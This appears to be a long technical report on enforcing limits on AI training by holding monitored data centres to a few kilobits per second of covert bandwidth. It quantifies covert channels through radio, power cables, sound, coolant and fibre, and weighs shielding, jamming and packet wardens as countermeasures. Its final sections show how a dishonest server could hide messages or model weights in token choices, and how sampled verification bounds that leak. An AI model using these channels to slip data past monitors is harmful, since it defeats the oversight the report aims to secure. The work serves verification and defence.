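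The latest measurements come from simulations of training over long-distance optical fibre in *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026). A toy model trained to completion needed 5 bits for each value in the update. One bit per value was enough for a 70-million-parameter language model, but only in the early part of training, and the same one-bit code failed on the toy model. Reddy concludes that the requirement is between 1 and 5 bits per value, and that nobody has measured it for a language model late in training. Covenant's average of 0.22 bits per parameter is lower because Covenant leaves most values out of each update.

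Reddy's results also suggest that a noisy covert channel could be good enough. Missing 2% of the updates raised the toy model's error by only about 0.8%, and the language model tolerated a 1% error rate in most of its bits. The exception was a small set of bits that give the scale for each block of values, where an error rate of one in a million ended the run. A violator would have to protect those bits carefully but could accept some errors in the rest.

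Sending updates less often further reduces the bandwidth needed. With 500 steps between updates instead of 30, and Covenant's compression, a 576-chip unit would need about 57 Mbit/s. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer cites work in which specialised models trained separately for about 10,000 chip-hours each before merging, and infers that developers could synchronise this rarely without losing efficiency. A 576-chip unit would complete 10,000 chip-hours in about 17 hours, so with Covenant's compression it would need roughly 250 kbit/s, only 50 times MIRI's limit. Faster chips would need more. Nobody has shown that such infrequent synchronisation works with this compression, and the approach may suit only knowledge that divides neatly into separate subjects.

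Using more groups also wastes computing. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight wastes about a third of it, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. Extending that trend to 347 units gives a factor of about three. This would inconvenience a violator but wouldn't stop one with enough chips.

A limit of 5 kbit/s per unit therefore seems safe against the known methods of spreading a large training run over many units. The most aggressive proposal would need about 50 times that bandwidth, and methods close to those that researchers have tried would need more than 10,000 times as much. These margins will shrink as the methods improve. Small experiments don't need the link, because, as Clymer points out, a developer could train thousands of small models in parallel, each on one rack, and send out only the results.

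### Small updates on the way in

All of this concerns training from scratch. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is ordinary inference.

In a scheme Clymer describes, the monitored machines generate attempts and a secret data centre uses the best ones to calculate improvements to the model. The monitored machines must then receive these improvements regularly, so ingress matters as much as egress.

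Recent research has made these updates much smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of the weights a model uses in its calculations do not change from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. The number format the chips use for these weights can only record a change larger than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value, and most changes are smaller. Sending only the changed weights cut an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiver could still reconstruct the model exactly. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar hundredfold reduction in *SparseRL-Sync*.

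A violator can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, which steer a 7-billion-parameter model through a set of fixed random matrices. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training every parameter.

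At 5 kbit/s, the times for bringing in an update vary enormously:

- a complete 7-billion-parameter model (14 gigabytes): 260 days
- Miahi and Belilovsky's exact update (140 megabytes): 2.6 days
- the smallest add-on of the usual kind for an 8-billion-parameter model (3 million numbers, about 6 megabytes): 2.7 hours
- the 13 numbers: 0.04 seconds

An ingress limit can thus keep out an unapproved model but not a small modification to an approved one already inside. The 13-number result is less alarming than it looks because it comes from small models doing mathematics, with answers that a program can check. It also depends on reinforcement learning. When Morris and colleagues trained the model on worked examples instead, they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Such a tiny update probably brings out abilities the model already had rather than teaching it a new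 body of knowledge.

Sending the attempts out is harder. Clymer thinks that a violator could discard all but the best 1%, because most attempts teach the model little. He cites an experiment in which performance began to fall once the developer kept fewer than one in 16. At 5 kbit/s, a 576-chip unit running at full speed could send out only one in 20,000 of the tokens it generates, which would require far more selective filtering than any he found in published research.

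Clymer suggests that keeping covert egress below 0.01% of permitted traffic would make the plan impractical with current methods. With the cap he uses, 100 kilobytes per second for a rack, that is 80 bits per second. MIRI's limit of 5 kbit/s for eight racks allows each rack 625 bits per second, about eight times Clymer's threshold.

Small projects would fit even within Clymer's limit. In one experiment, Morris and colleagues had the model attempt each of 7,500 maths problems four times, and went through the set three times. That makes 90,000 attempts of at most 4,096 tokens each. Sending all of them out of one unit at 5 kbit/s would take no more than 15 days. A leading developer's reinforcement learning involves far more attempts, and far longer ones, so the limit would hinder it.

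### When tightening stops paying

How much a tighter bandwidth limit helps depends on how much computing is in undeclared data centres. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, gives an optimistic estimate that as little as 0.1% of the world's AI computing could be unmonitored. Clymer considers 5% plausible. He notes that intelligence agencies' estimates of hidden military equipment have typically been wrong by about 15%, and expects computing to be easier to count than missiles, but not easy enough to rule out a 5% diversion.

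Suppose that a share u of the computing is unmonitored and runs at full speed, while limits slow training on the rest by a factor s. The effective capacity for forbidden training, as a fraction of the original, is

u + (1 − u) / s.

With u at 0.1%, a hundredfold slowdown leaves 1.1% of the original capacity and a thousandfold slowdown leaves 0.2%. A 10,000-fold slowdown still leaves 0.11%, because nearly all of the remaining capacity is then in the hidden machines, which tightening does not affect. With u at 5%, the returns from tightening diminish much sooner. A twentyfold slowdown leaves about 10%, and even an infinite one leaves 5%. As a rule of thumb, once s reaches 1/u, further tightening can at best halve the remaining capacity.

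For training spread over several units, a limit of 5 kbit/s is already past this point in most cases. With 500 steps between updates, waiting for each exchange would slow training on 576-chip units by a factor of about 11,000. With Clymer's infrequent merging, the factor would be only about 50. That would be enough if 5% of computing is hidden, but a verifier who believed the 0.1% estimate and took Clymer's proposal seriously might want to tighten the limit to around 250 bit/s per unit.

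The formula treats the hidden and monitored machines as if they worked separately. Clymer's plan for reinforcement learning has them work together, so the monitored machines add more than the formula suggests. Under that plan, tightening egress remains useful at lower limits than the formula suggests, because it cuts the supply of training data to the hidden machines.

Hidden sites also limit what the verifier can achieve against secret inference. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, and it has grown considerably since. If even 0.1% of that were hidden, those 15,700 chips could run forbidden inference continuously without a covert channel. If the hidden share is closer to 5%, or nearly 800,000 chips, the verifier would probably gain more by looking for hidden sites than by cutting covert bandwidth by another few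 kilobits at the sites it already monitors.

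## Sealing the building: physical channels and the cost of suppressing them

Network taps cover only the official cables. To hold a monitored unit to a few kilobits per second, the verifier must also restrict every physical route around those cables. The building belongs to the prover, who may have hidden equipment in it. The verifier can weaken a hidden signal before it reaches a receiver, add noise to mask it, and restrict which frequencies get through.

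### How faint a signal has to be

These quantities determine a channel's capacity, C, through the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the width of the frequency band in hertz. S and N are the signal and noise power at the receiver, so a wall between the sender and the receiver lowers S even if the sender transmits at the same power. The logarithm converts the number of signal strengths that the receiver can tell apart into bits. If S/N varies with frequency, engineers apply the formula to narrow slices of the band and add the results.

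Engineers usually give S/N in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. At 20 dB the signal is a hundred times stronger than the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the signal is a hundred times weaker. Suppressing the signal reduces capacity slowly at first. Going from 20 dB to 0 dB cuts it less than sevenfold, from 6.66 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth to 1, while going on to −20 dB cuts it another 70-fold. Once the noise is much stronger than the signal, C is roughly 1.44 × B × S/N, so each further 10 dB of suppression cuts capacity about tenfold.

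MIRI works through two targets. Holding capacity to 1% of the bandwidth requires

log₂(1 + S/N) = 0.01, so S/N = 2^0.01 − 1 ≈ 0.007, or about −22 dB.

The noise then has to be about 140 times stronger than the signal. This would be far too lax for radio, because 1% of a band 1 GHz wide is still 10 million bits per second. To get only 1 kbit/s from that band, the verifier must reduce capacity to a millionth of the bandwidth:

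S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007, or about −62 dB.

The noise must now be 1.4 million times stronger. Wide bands are hard to defend because the prover can transmit at any frequency in the band, so the verifier has to cover all of them. Spreading the same jamming power over ten times the bandwidth leaves only a tenth of the noise at each frequency.

### What the known channels can carry

Some experiments use only software to make a computer's ordinary components give off a signal. Others use purpose-built transmitters, which a prover might hide inside a server. The table gives the highest rate that researchers have measured or estimated for each route, and the main countermeasures.

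| Route | Ordinary components | Purpose-built equipment | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kbit/s at close range, 100 kbit/s through a wall | many Mbit/s, as in Wi-Fi | metal enclosure, jamming |
| Power cables | 1 kbit/s | several Mbit/s or more | filters, jamming |
| Sound in air | 230 bit/s at 11 m | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m, 180 kbit/s at 6 m | metal walls, bends in ducts, jamming |
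| Sound in solids | – | 17 Mbit/s through steel | air gaps, vibration mounts |
| Cooling water | – | around 1 Mbit/s (estimate) | a break in the water column, grounding |
| Optical fibre | – | Mbit/s or more (estimate) | re-emitting the light, inspection |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bit/s at 1.5 m | 100 bit/s through 1 mm of aluminium | none in MIRI's design |

Channels that use only ordinary components are mostly slow. *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2022) lists 20 with a measured rate. The paper's own channel, which uses radio emissions from a computer's memory clock, reached 300,000 bits per second. None of the others exceeded 4,000, so 19 of the 20 would fit within a limit of 5,000 bits per second. However, each figure is for a single computer, and a monitored unit contains many.

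The memory-clock channel is a serious problem because it needs no special transmitter. It carried 100,000 bits per second through a 15 cm thick wall with few errors, and about 1,000 bits per second over 6 metres. A metal computer case shortened its range but did not stop it.

Power cables also need early attention. *PowerHammer* (2018) reports sending 1,000 bits per second without errors from a desktop PC to a current sensor on its power cable. A server's error-free rate was only 100 bits per second, or about 330 if the receiver could tolerate errors in 5% of the bits. When the sensor was at the electrical panel for the whole floor, noise from other equipment reduced the PC's rate to about 10 bits per second. Purpose-built power-line modems, which households already use, reach megabits per second. AI chips draw enough power to disturb the electricity supply, and *Bit2Watt* (2026) warns that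 such disturbances could also carry data.

Sound can carry data quickly, especially through metal. Jiang and Wright (2017), in *Indoor airborne ultrasonic wireless communication using OFDM methods*, sent 800,000 bits per second through 0.7 metres of air and 45,000 over 11 metres. *A high-performance ultrasonic system for the simultaneous transmission of data and power* describes a link that carried 17.37 million bits per second through 63.5 mm of steel. Ashdown (2012), in *High-rate ultrasonic data communication through metallic barriers using MIMO-OFDM techniques*, calculated that seven such links side by side could in theory exceed a billion bits per second. But the links through metal are laboratory setups that use carefully aligned devices on clean, flat surfaces. An experiment that MIRI cites reached only 19,200 bits per second with two steel plates separated by 10 cm of fluid.

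For cooling water, there is less to go on. MIRI cites a rate of 4 million bits per second for sound, but the study behind it, Chakraborty, Wilt and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating channel capacity and power transfer efficiency of a multi-layer acoustic-electric channel*, concerns sound crossing a layer of water between two steel walls, not travelling along a pipe. Water also conducts electrical signals, and here MIRI offers a rough calculation. A signal of 10 millivolts competes with 0.2 millivolts of noise in a band of 100,000 hertz. Power goes up with the square of the voltage, so S/N is 50² = 2,500, and

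C = 100,000 × log₂(2,501) ≈ 1.1 million bits per second.

MIRI estimates 1.5 million and considers hundreds of thousands the cautious figure. With either figure, an untreated coolant line could carry a hundred times as much data as a 5 kbit/s limit allows.

Optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick, so the prover could hide a strand inside almost any solid object. The official fibres can leak as well, for example through wavelengths of light that the verifier's tap doesn't register. MIRI expects megabits per second to be possible.

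MIRI believes that the list of physical channels is finite and that a verifier can cover it completely. It acknowledges that this is a strong claim and invites people to find gaps. The case for a limit depends on this claim, because a formula can't bound a channel that nobody has thought of.

### Weakening the signal

An enclosure lowers S, and for most radio frequencies its metal can be thin. At 800 MHz, one millimetre of steel would in theory weaken a signal by more than 1,000 dB, so practically all leakage is through doors, vents and cable openings. MIRI's example design covers at least five sides of an eight-rack unit with sheet metal, puts more sheet metal between the racks, and runs the air, water and cables through ducts with at least two right-angled bends. These barriers also weaken airborne ultrasound, by about 88 dB at a metal panel and another 15 to 25 dB at each bend.

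Metal shields much less effectively at low frequencies. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 RF Shielded Enclosures* (2012) lists a commercial product's magnetic shielding as 100 dB at 200 kHz, 56 dB at 10 kHz and only 20 dB at 1 kHz. MIRI accepts this weakness because the bandwidth is small at these frequencies. Magnetic channels through metal have so far carried no more than about 100 bits per second.

Breaking a conducting path also lowers S, often very cheaply. The racks should not touch each other or the enclosure, and should stand on vibration-absorbing mounts. Cooling pipes can carry both sound and voltage, so MIRI suggests letting the water fall through open air into a transparent plastic tank, where an inspector can see that nothing bridges the gap. Grounding the pipes and the water to the enclosure removes most of the electrical signal.

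A power filter reduces both S and B. It blocks high frequencies, which narrows the band available to the prover, and it weakens any signal that still leaks through above the cut-off. But it has to let the mains current through, and a filter that cuts off too close to the mains frequency wastes power. Commercial filters built to government security standards typically still pass frequencies up to a few kilohertz. Most ordinary filters don't help, because they target interference at higher frequencies than the signals in *PowerHammer*, which stay below 24 kHz.

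### Adding noise and listening through it

A jammer raises N with noise that the prover can't predict and so can't subtract. Used alone, it would also keep the verifier's own sensors from detecting a hidden signal. MIRI proposes a technique from electronic warfare called look-through, which lets the verifier jam and listen at once. In one version, the jammer pauses at unpredictable moments, so briefly that a hidden sender has no time to fall silent. This is easiest with sound, which travels slowly. In the other version, the jammer runs continuously, and the verifier subtracts its exact, known noise from what the sensor picks up. Engineers have cancelled 39 dB of noise this way with commodity radios.

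Jamming thus raises N, and the sensor lowers S by forcing the prover to transmit at low power. Suppose the sensor detects any hidden signal at least as strong as the noise it fails to subtract. The prover must then stay 39 dB below the jammer. This allows about 1.8 bits per second in a 10 kHz band, such as a filtered power cable might leave open, and about 180,000 bits per second in a 1 GHz radio band. To limit the radio band to 1 kbit/s, the verifier would need to lower S/N by a further 23 dB.

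Whether the enclosure can supply those 23 dB depends on where the jammer is. MIRI's calculation reduces the signal by the enclosure's attenuation but leaves the noise at full strength. This is correct for a signal coming in from outside, because only the signal has to pass through the wall. In the example design, though, the jammer is inside the enclosure, so the wall weakens its noise as much as it weakens an outgoing signal. The signal-to-noise ratio for a receiver outside therefore hardly changes until the jamming has faded to the level of the natural background noise. To limit outgoing signals, the verifier may need more sensitive sensors, better shielding or a second jammer outside the wall. Jamming outside the wall could raise legal problems that the enclosure might otherwise avoid.

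The kind of noise also matters. Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary random noise only slightly affected their memory-clock channel, because the receiver knew the signal's pattern and could pick it out. They recommend noise that imitates the pattern. A verifier who relies on the formula should therefore use the S/N that remains after the best processing a receiver could do, which a simple power meter does not measure.

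On power lines, a jammer at the main electrical panel doesn't protect the cable between the panel and the computer, so the verifier needs a jammer on each cable. *PowerHammer* also considers running random work on the computers to mask the signal, but this slows down legitimate jobs. According to the paper, sensors may not reliably detect a hidden signal on a noisy line. Look-through is meant to solve this problem, but Cankaya still lists a hardware demonstration as an open research question.

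### Fresh light and hidden parts

For the official fibres, the most thorough defence is optical-electrical-optical conversion. A device that the verifier controls receives the light, turns it into an electrical signal, and sends the same bits onwards with its own laser. No light from the prover's equipment leaves the enclosure, so S falls to zero for any message in an extra wavelength or in the polarisation of the light. B effectively shrinks to what the verifier's laser emits. Messages hidden in the bits still get through, as do messages hidden in their timing unless the device changes it.

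The cost depends on the unit's workload. If the unit runs inference on its own, MIRI thinks a handful of transceivers would be enough, at a few hundred dollars each. The worst case is pre-training spread over many units, which would require hundreds of fast transceivers per unit, costing up to several percent of the price of the servers. Where this is too expensive, the verifier could switch one sensor at random between many fibres and keep its sensitivity secret, which would deter covert communication but not block it.

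Inspection lowers S by removing strong transmitters and sensitive receivers, and lowers B by removing devices that can work at high frequencies. An inspector has a reasonable chance of finding an ultrasonic transducer, because it has no legitimate purpose in an AI server and must touch the air or the metal to work. X-rays can show differences from a known good part. Devices that the prover has built into ordinary-looking components at the factory are the hardest to find. MIRI is unsure whether destroying sampled hardware in a laboratory would reliably find them, and has only an intuition that the threat of such testing would discourage a prover.

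The verifier must also protect the defences themselves. MIRI considers the possibility that someone could dig a tunnel and drill into a rack from below. It suggests placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack, because the glass would shatter if drilled.

### Sixty-four power cables

If the power cables are filtered but not jammed, they alone can exceed a limit of 5 kbit/s by a factor of more than a hundred. Each of MIRI's eight-rack units has 64 of these cables. If the filters leave 10 kHz open, one cable can carry 10,000 bits per second when the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 66,600 when the signal is a hundred times as strong as the noise. The 64 cables together can therefore carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second.

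MIRI expects jamming with noise subtraction to reduce the leak to tens of bits per second per cable. At 10 bits per second each, the 64 cables leak 640 bits per second in total. At 20 they leak 1,280, which exceeds a limit of 1 kbit/s, and at 80 they leak 5,120, which exceeds a limit of 5 kbit/s. These totals exclude any leaks through radio, sound or light.

The next table shows what different limits would require. Each column shows the requirements for one channel on the generous assumption that it may use the entire allowance. The 14 bit/s limit is the share each of 347 units gets if a 5 kbit/s limit applies to a whole building with 200,000 chips.

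| Limit per unit | S/N needed in a 1 GHz radio band | Allowance per power cable | S/N needed in each cable (10 kHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kbit/s | −42 dB | 1,560 bit/s | −9 dB |
| 5 kbit/s | −55 dB | 78 bit/s | −23 dB |
| 1 kbit/s | −62 dB | 16 bit/s | −30 dB |
| 14 bit/s | −80 dB | 0.2 bit/s | −48 dB |
| 1 bit/s | −92 dB | 0.02 bit/s | −60 dB |

By this estimate, a limit of 5 kbit/s per unit looks achievable for the cables if noise subtraction works about as well on power lines as it does in radios. A limit of 1 kbit/s leaves some margin, but not much once the other channels are counted. At 14 bit/s, the cables would need 9 dB more than the best figure MIRI cites for noise subtraction.

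Using fewer, thicker cables would ease this by reducing the number of channels, though each cable would need a larger filter. If the main worry is data leaving the building, the verifier could put its strictest filters where the mains supply enters, since far fewer cables cross that boundary. The drop from 1,000 to 10 bits per second in *PowerHammer* suggests signals become much harder to read by the time they reach a shared panel. But that test used a single PC in an office-like laboratory, and thousands of AI servers acting together could produce a far stronger signal.

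### What the parts would cost

MIRI estimates that the parts for one eight-rack unit would cost about $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million per rack, the hardware inside is worth $32 million, so the defences would add roughly 0.1% to 0.5% to its cost. Equipping all 347 units in the example building would cost $12 million to $52 million, compared with about $11 billion for the racks. Cankaya thinks that governments and companies would probably accept a whole verification system that cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

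These figures come from the same three weeks of desk research, without a prototype, and MIRI describes the price list as work in progress. The raw steel for an entire enclosure costs only $310 to $445. The power filters are probably the largest expense, and their price is the least certain because manufacturers now make them to order, largely by hand. For its lower figure, MIRI added up the costs of the main components and doubled the total to cover assembly and testing. Even if the whole sum were spent on the power cables, there would be only about $550 to $2,300 per cable for the filter, jammer and sensor.

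The estimate of 0.1% to 0.5% also leaves out guards, inspectors and destroyed hardware. Taking apart ten racks could destroy up to $40 million of equipment, about the cost of fitting out the whole building. Over several years, inspections could easily cost more than the filters and jammers, so the estimate probably covers only the cheapest part of the system.

### Lessons from secure rooms

Governments have protected rooms against such leaks for decades, in a field known by the US codename TEMPEST. It became public knowledge in 1985, when Wim van Eck showed that someone outside a building could pick up a monitor's radio emissions and reconstruct the picture on the screen. Stricter rooms today follow NSA 94-106, set out in the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, this standard requires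 shielding on all six sides, special doors, filters, and treated openings for every pipe and cable. Such rooms can weaken radio signals by 100 dB at frequencies up to 10 GHz.

Most of the secure rooms in the United States have less demanding requirements. A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room for handling highly classified material, follows a standard called ICD 705. The standard often relies on the distance between the room and the edge of the site, and a room that meets it may still let radio signals out. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the cost of large SCIFs at around $500 per square foot, and says smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000.

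MIRI's enclosure uses 68 square metres of sheet metal, enough to enclose a floor area of roughly 250 square feet. At $1,000 per square foot, a SCIF of that size would cost $250,000, or about 0.8% of the value of the racks inside, which is less than twice MIRI's upper estimate. The comparison is imperfect, because a SCIF is designed for desks and people rather than for racks that need heavy power cables and a lot of cooling, and a room that met NSA 94-106 would cost more. But AI hardware is so expensive per square foot that the cost of building a secure room is small by comparison.

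Time and skilled labour are probably the larger obstacles. SCIF construction requires constant supervision and workers with security clearances, and everyone on the job must be a US citizen, according to Plante Moran. In March 2025 the US government tightened the radio-shielding rules in ICD 705, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* describes the upgrade as expensive for many existing rooms. Agencies generally have four to five years to comply, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, and some will have to strip rooms back to the bare shell. Cankaya wants a verification system that governments can install within weeks or months and considers TEMPEST-grade rooms unsuitable for mass deployment.

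The owner of a secure room such as a SCIF also wants to keep its secrets in, so the shielding mainly has to contain accidental emissions from equipment that isn't designed to leak. In a monitored data centre, the owner may send signals deliberately, perhaps with a hidden transmitter much stronger than any accidental leak, so the same 100 dB of shielding guarantees less. This is why MIRI adds jammers, sensors and inspections to a much cheaper enclosure.

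### What a stricter limit adds

Nobody has published what it costs to hold covert bandwidth to each level. The formula shows that once a signal is well below the noise, making the limit ten times stricter takes another 10 dB of suppression on every channel. Some of that suppression is cheap. A stronger jammer or one more bend in a duct may be enough, and going from 5 kbit/s to 1 kbit/s takes only 7 dB.

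The cost probably jumps each time the limit falls low enough that the verifier can no longer ignore another channel. The first jump comes at around 100 bits per second per unit, where slow magnetic signals begin to matter. Thin steel barely weakens these signals, so the verifier would need heavier shielding designed for low frequencies, or noise at those frequencies around every unit. Heat matters only at a much lower limit, since the thermal channels that Zhan and colleagues list carried at most 0.03 bits per second.

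Distance may be the cheapest defence against magnetic signals. The fastest magnetic channel in the same list worked over only 1.5 metres, and 30% of its bits arrived wrong. A guarded strip a few metres wide around the outer wall of the data hall could keep such signals from reaching a receiver outside. However, it would take up space and would not stop signals between neighbouring units. To limit each unit to 14 bits per second, the verifier would have to deal with those signals as well.

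## Cleaning the permitted traffic: packets, timing and model outputs

Even if the building is perfectly sealed, customers' answers still have to leave through the official cables. A single link may carry 100 billion bits per second, so a limit of 5 kbit/s lets the prover misuse no more than one bit in 20 million. To get that low, the verifier must take away almost every choice the prover has over the packets' headers, their timing and order, and the answers themselves.

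### A gateway that neither side has to trust

For headers and timing, Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device, which combines an active warden with a tap that hashes the traffic. Simmons described the idea of such wardens in 1984, other researchers wrote a software version in 2003, and a team at Rice University built a fast one, NetWarden, from a programmable network switch in 2020. These earlier designs were meant for an owner who trusted the device. Under an agreement between rivals, the prover could let hidden messages through if it alone controlled the warden, and the verifier could steal secrets if it had sole control.

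Every packet has a header with delivery information, and some header fields hold arbitrary numbers. For example, a computer opening a connection typically picks a port number between 32,768 and 60,999, a choice that can carry almost 15 bits. Even choosing between two ports 1,000 times a second would leak about 10 megabytes a day.

The warden can set some fields to zero, such as the padding that fills up short packets. Other fields have to stay unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess them might hijack the connection. The warden overwrites these with random numbers. Whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together with a coin-flip protocol:

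1. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
3. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match.

The result is random as long as at least one side picks honestly, and the commitments prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait. The warden must use them in order, since it could otherwise send a signal by skipping some.

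The warden must also store each port replacement, or replies would get lost. This takes about 200 bytes per connection, and NetWarden's switch could track 200,000 connections at once. A chip that produces 2,000 tokens per second and takes 30 milliseconds per step generates about 60 answers at a time. If every answer has its own connection, one such switch could serve about 3,300 chips, and a cluster of 200,000 chips would need 60 switches. Cankaya and colleagues also expect to spread the work over many devices, perhaps one per pod.

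The warden removes signals in the timing by holding packets in a buffer and sending them out again on a fixed schedule. The verifier's hashing chip could also signal to its owner by delaying some hashes, so the hashes pass through a second re-timing stage, which the prover controls. The prover already checks the hashes through an optical splitter, and a second splitter gives the verifier's chip a copy of what leaves the prover's re-timer, so the chip can detect any changes. Both sides can also watch the warden's output and confirm that it used the agreed random numbers, so the design needs no chip that both sides trust.

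The device would normally sit just inside the point where encryption to the outside world ends, so that it can hash readable data. If the prover also encrypts its internal links, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the prover keeps the keys for later audits. The prover could hide a message in its choice of keys, so the keys might also have to come from coin flips.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The prover also needs to store the records. A year of answers from 100,000 chips at full load would fill 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, which would cost about €22.5 million. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper and that the prover compresses nothing.

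Nobody has yet built the complete device. Its individual parts have precedents at 100 Gbit/s, but the team's own Python simulation reached only about 39 Mbit/s. A treaty would probably need a warden hardwired into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. According to Cankaya's system overview, no one has made such a warden.

### What the gateway lets through

Re-timing does not remove every signal, because the prover can still decide how many packets to send in each window. With windows of 10 milliseconds and packets of 200 bytes, a 100 Gbit/s link can carry

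100 billion × 0.01 ÷ 1,600 = 625,000 packets per window.

Choosing a number up to 625,000 conveys about 19 bits (log₂ 625,000), or 1,900 bit/s per link at 100 windows a second. A cluster of 200,000 chips would need seven such links to stream its answers at full load, and together they would leak about 13 kbit/s.

The order of the packets could carry far more. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in 3.6 million different orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. If all 625,000 packets in a window belonged to different connections, their order could carry 11 million bits, or more than 1 Gbit/s per link. Most research on covert timing looks at a single connection, where this problem doesn't arise, but here the prover controls all the connections.

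Cankaya and colleagues would fix both problems by having the warden give each connection a fixed number of packets per window and a fixed place in the order. The stream then reveals only when connections open and close. They expect the remaining leak to be much smaller but don't estimate its size.

The leak through the timing of connection closures may not be negligible. If each answer has its own connection, answers average 600 tokens, and a server can delay closing a connection by one window without arousing suspicion, the server can leak one bit per answer. That amounts to about 1,900 bit/s for a unit of 576 chips and 670 kbit/s for the whole cluster. Keeping connections open for longer, or closing them only at fixed times, would reduce these rates.

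Faked hardware failures could carry far less information, roughly 1,000 bits a day for the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues based this estimate on the failure rate in Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips, because they found no equivalent data for inference.

#### Traffic going in

The gateway cleans the headers of incoming packets but does not limit how much hidden information their contents can carry. People can type or upload whatever they like, and no calculation can predict it. A device could in principle rephrase questions and re-encode images without changing their meaning, but this might make the answers worse, so Cankaya and colleagues leave it to future work.

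This device therefore cannot enforce an ingress limit of a few kilobits per second. The 140-megabyte model update would take 2.6 days to smuggle in at 5 kbit/s, but it could arrive in about a second if the prover hid it in video uploads that used 1% of a 100 Gbit/s link. The gateway hashes these uploads, so auditors could examine them later, but they would have to recognise the hidden data in what looks like ordinary video.

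### How a model's wording can carry a message

The largest remaining channel is the text of the answers. For each position in an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random. If "big" and "large" each have a probability of 50%, a dishonest server can send one bit by choosing between them itself, and the text still reads as naturally.

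A fixed random seed removes most of this freedom. Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In one common method, the software divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each token and as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the random number. If "big" covers the first half and the number is 0.3, the software must pick "big", and anyone who knows the seed can check this.

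The server must not be able to choose the seed. If it could try 1,000 seeds and choose which answer to send, it could hide about 10 bits in each answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that seeds come from a trusted source and that the server can't keep retrying. Under an agreement, the gateway's coin flips might supply the seeds.

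Even with a fixed seed, rounding errors leave the server some choice of output, because they can vary with the number of requests a chip is handling at once. The boundary between "big" and "large" might lie at 0.49999 in one run and 0.50001 in the next. If the random number is 0.5, an honest run could produce either word, so the server can choose between them.

Such cases are uncommon. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation. Most of the variation in the commercial service therefore probably comes from changing operating conditions, such as server load.

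### Putting a bound on the remaining freedom

Rinberg and colleagues try to stop an attacker who has taken over a company's inference server and is smuggling out the model's weights by hiding them in its answers. A separate, trusted server checks a random sample of the answers. It feeds each question and its recorded answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the model's predictions at every position. This is roughly three to five times more efficient than generating the answer again, and one differing token does not spoil the comparison for all the tokens after it.

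The score for each token comes from DiFR, a method for checking inference despite rounding differences, which Karvonen and colleagues published in a parallel paper. vLLM, a popular program for running models, adds seeded random noise to each token's score and picks the highest. The checker recreates this noise and estimates how likely it is that small rounding errors could have made the recorded token win. The result determines how much information the token could have carried:

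- If rounding could plausibly explain the token, the checker accepts it. A sender could have used any other token that the checker would also accept, so the limit is log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens. With only one acceptable token, this is zero.
- If rounding is an unlikely explanation but the token was among the model's top eight choices, the checker marks it as suspicious and counts 3 bits (log₂ 8).
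- Any other token counts as dangerous. It could have come from anywhere in the vocabulary, so it may carry about 17 bits.

Adding these figures up gives a ceiling on the leak without any guesswork about the sender's code.

The team tested this on two Llama and two Qwen open models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was less than 0.5% of the 17 bits per token that an unchecked server could send, a slowdown of at least 200 times. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the method only slightly.

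The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract has "10⁻²", which is 1%, while the list of contributions has "10⁻²%", which is 0.01%. The lower figure is probably right, because the plots show the rate in per cent and Cankaya and colleagues cite it as 10⁻⁴. At 1%, the checker would wrongly flag about six tokens as dangerous in an honest 600-token answer. At 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about one token in every 17 such answers. The lower rate is also based on few cases, since 0.01% of the roughly 250,000 tokens tested is only 25.

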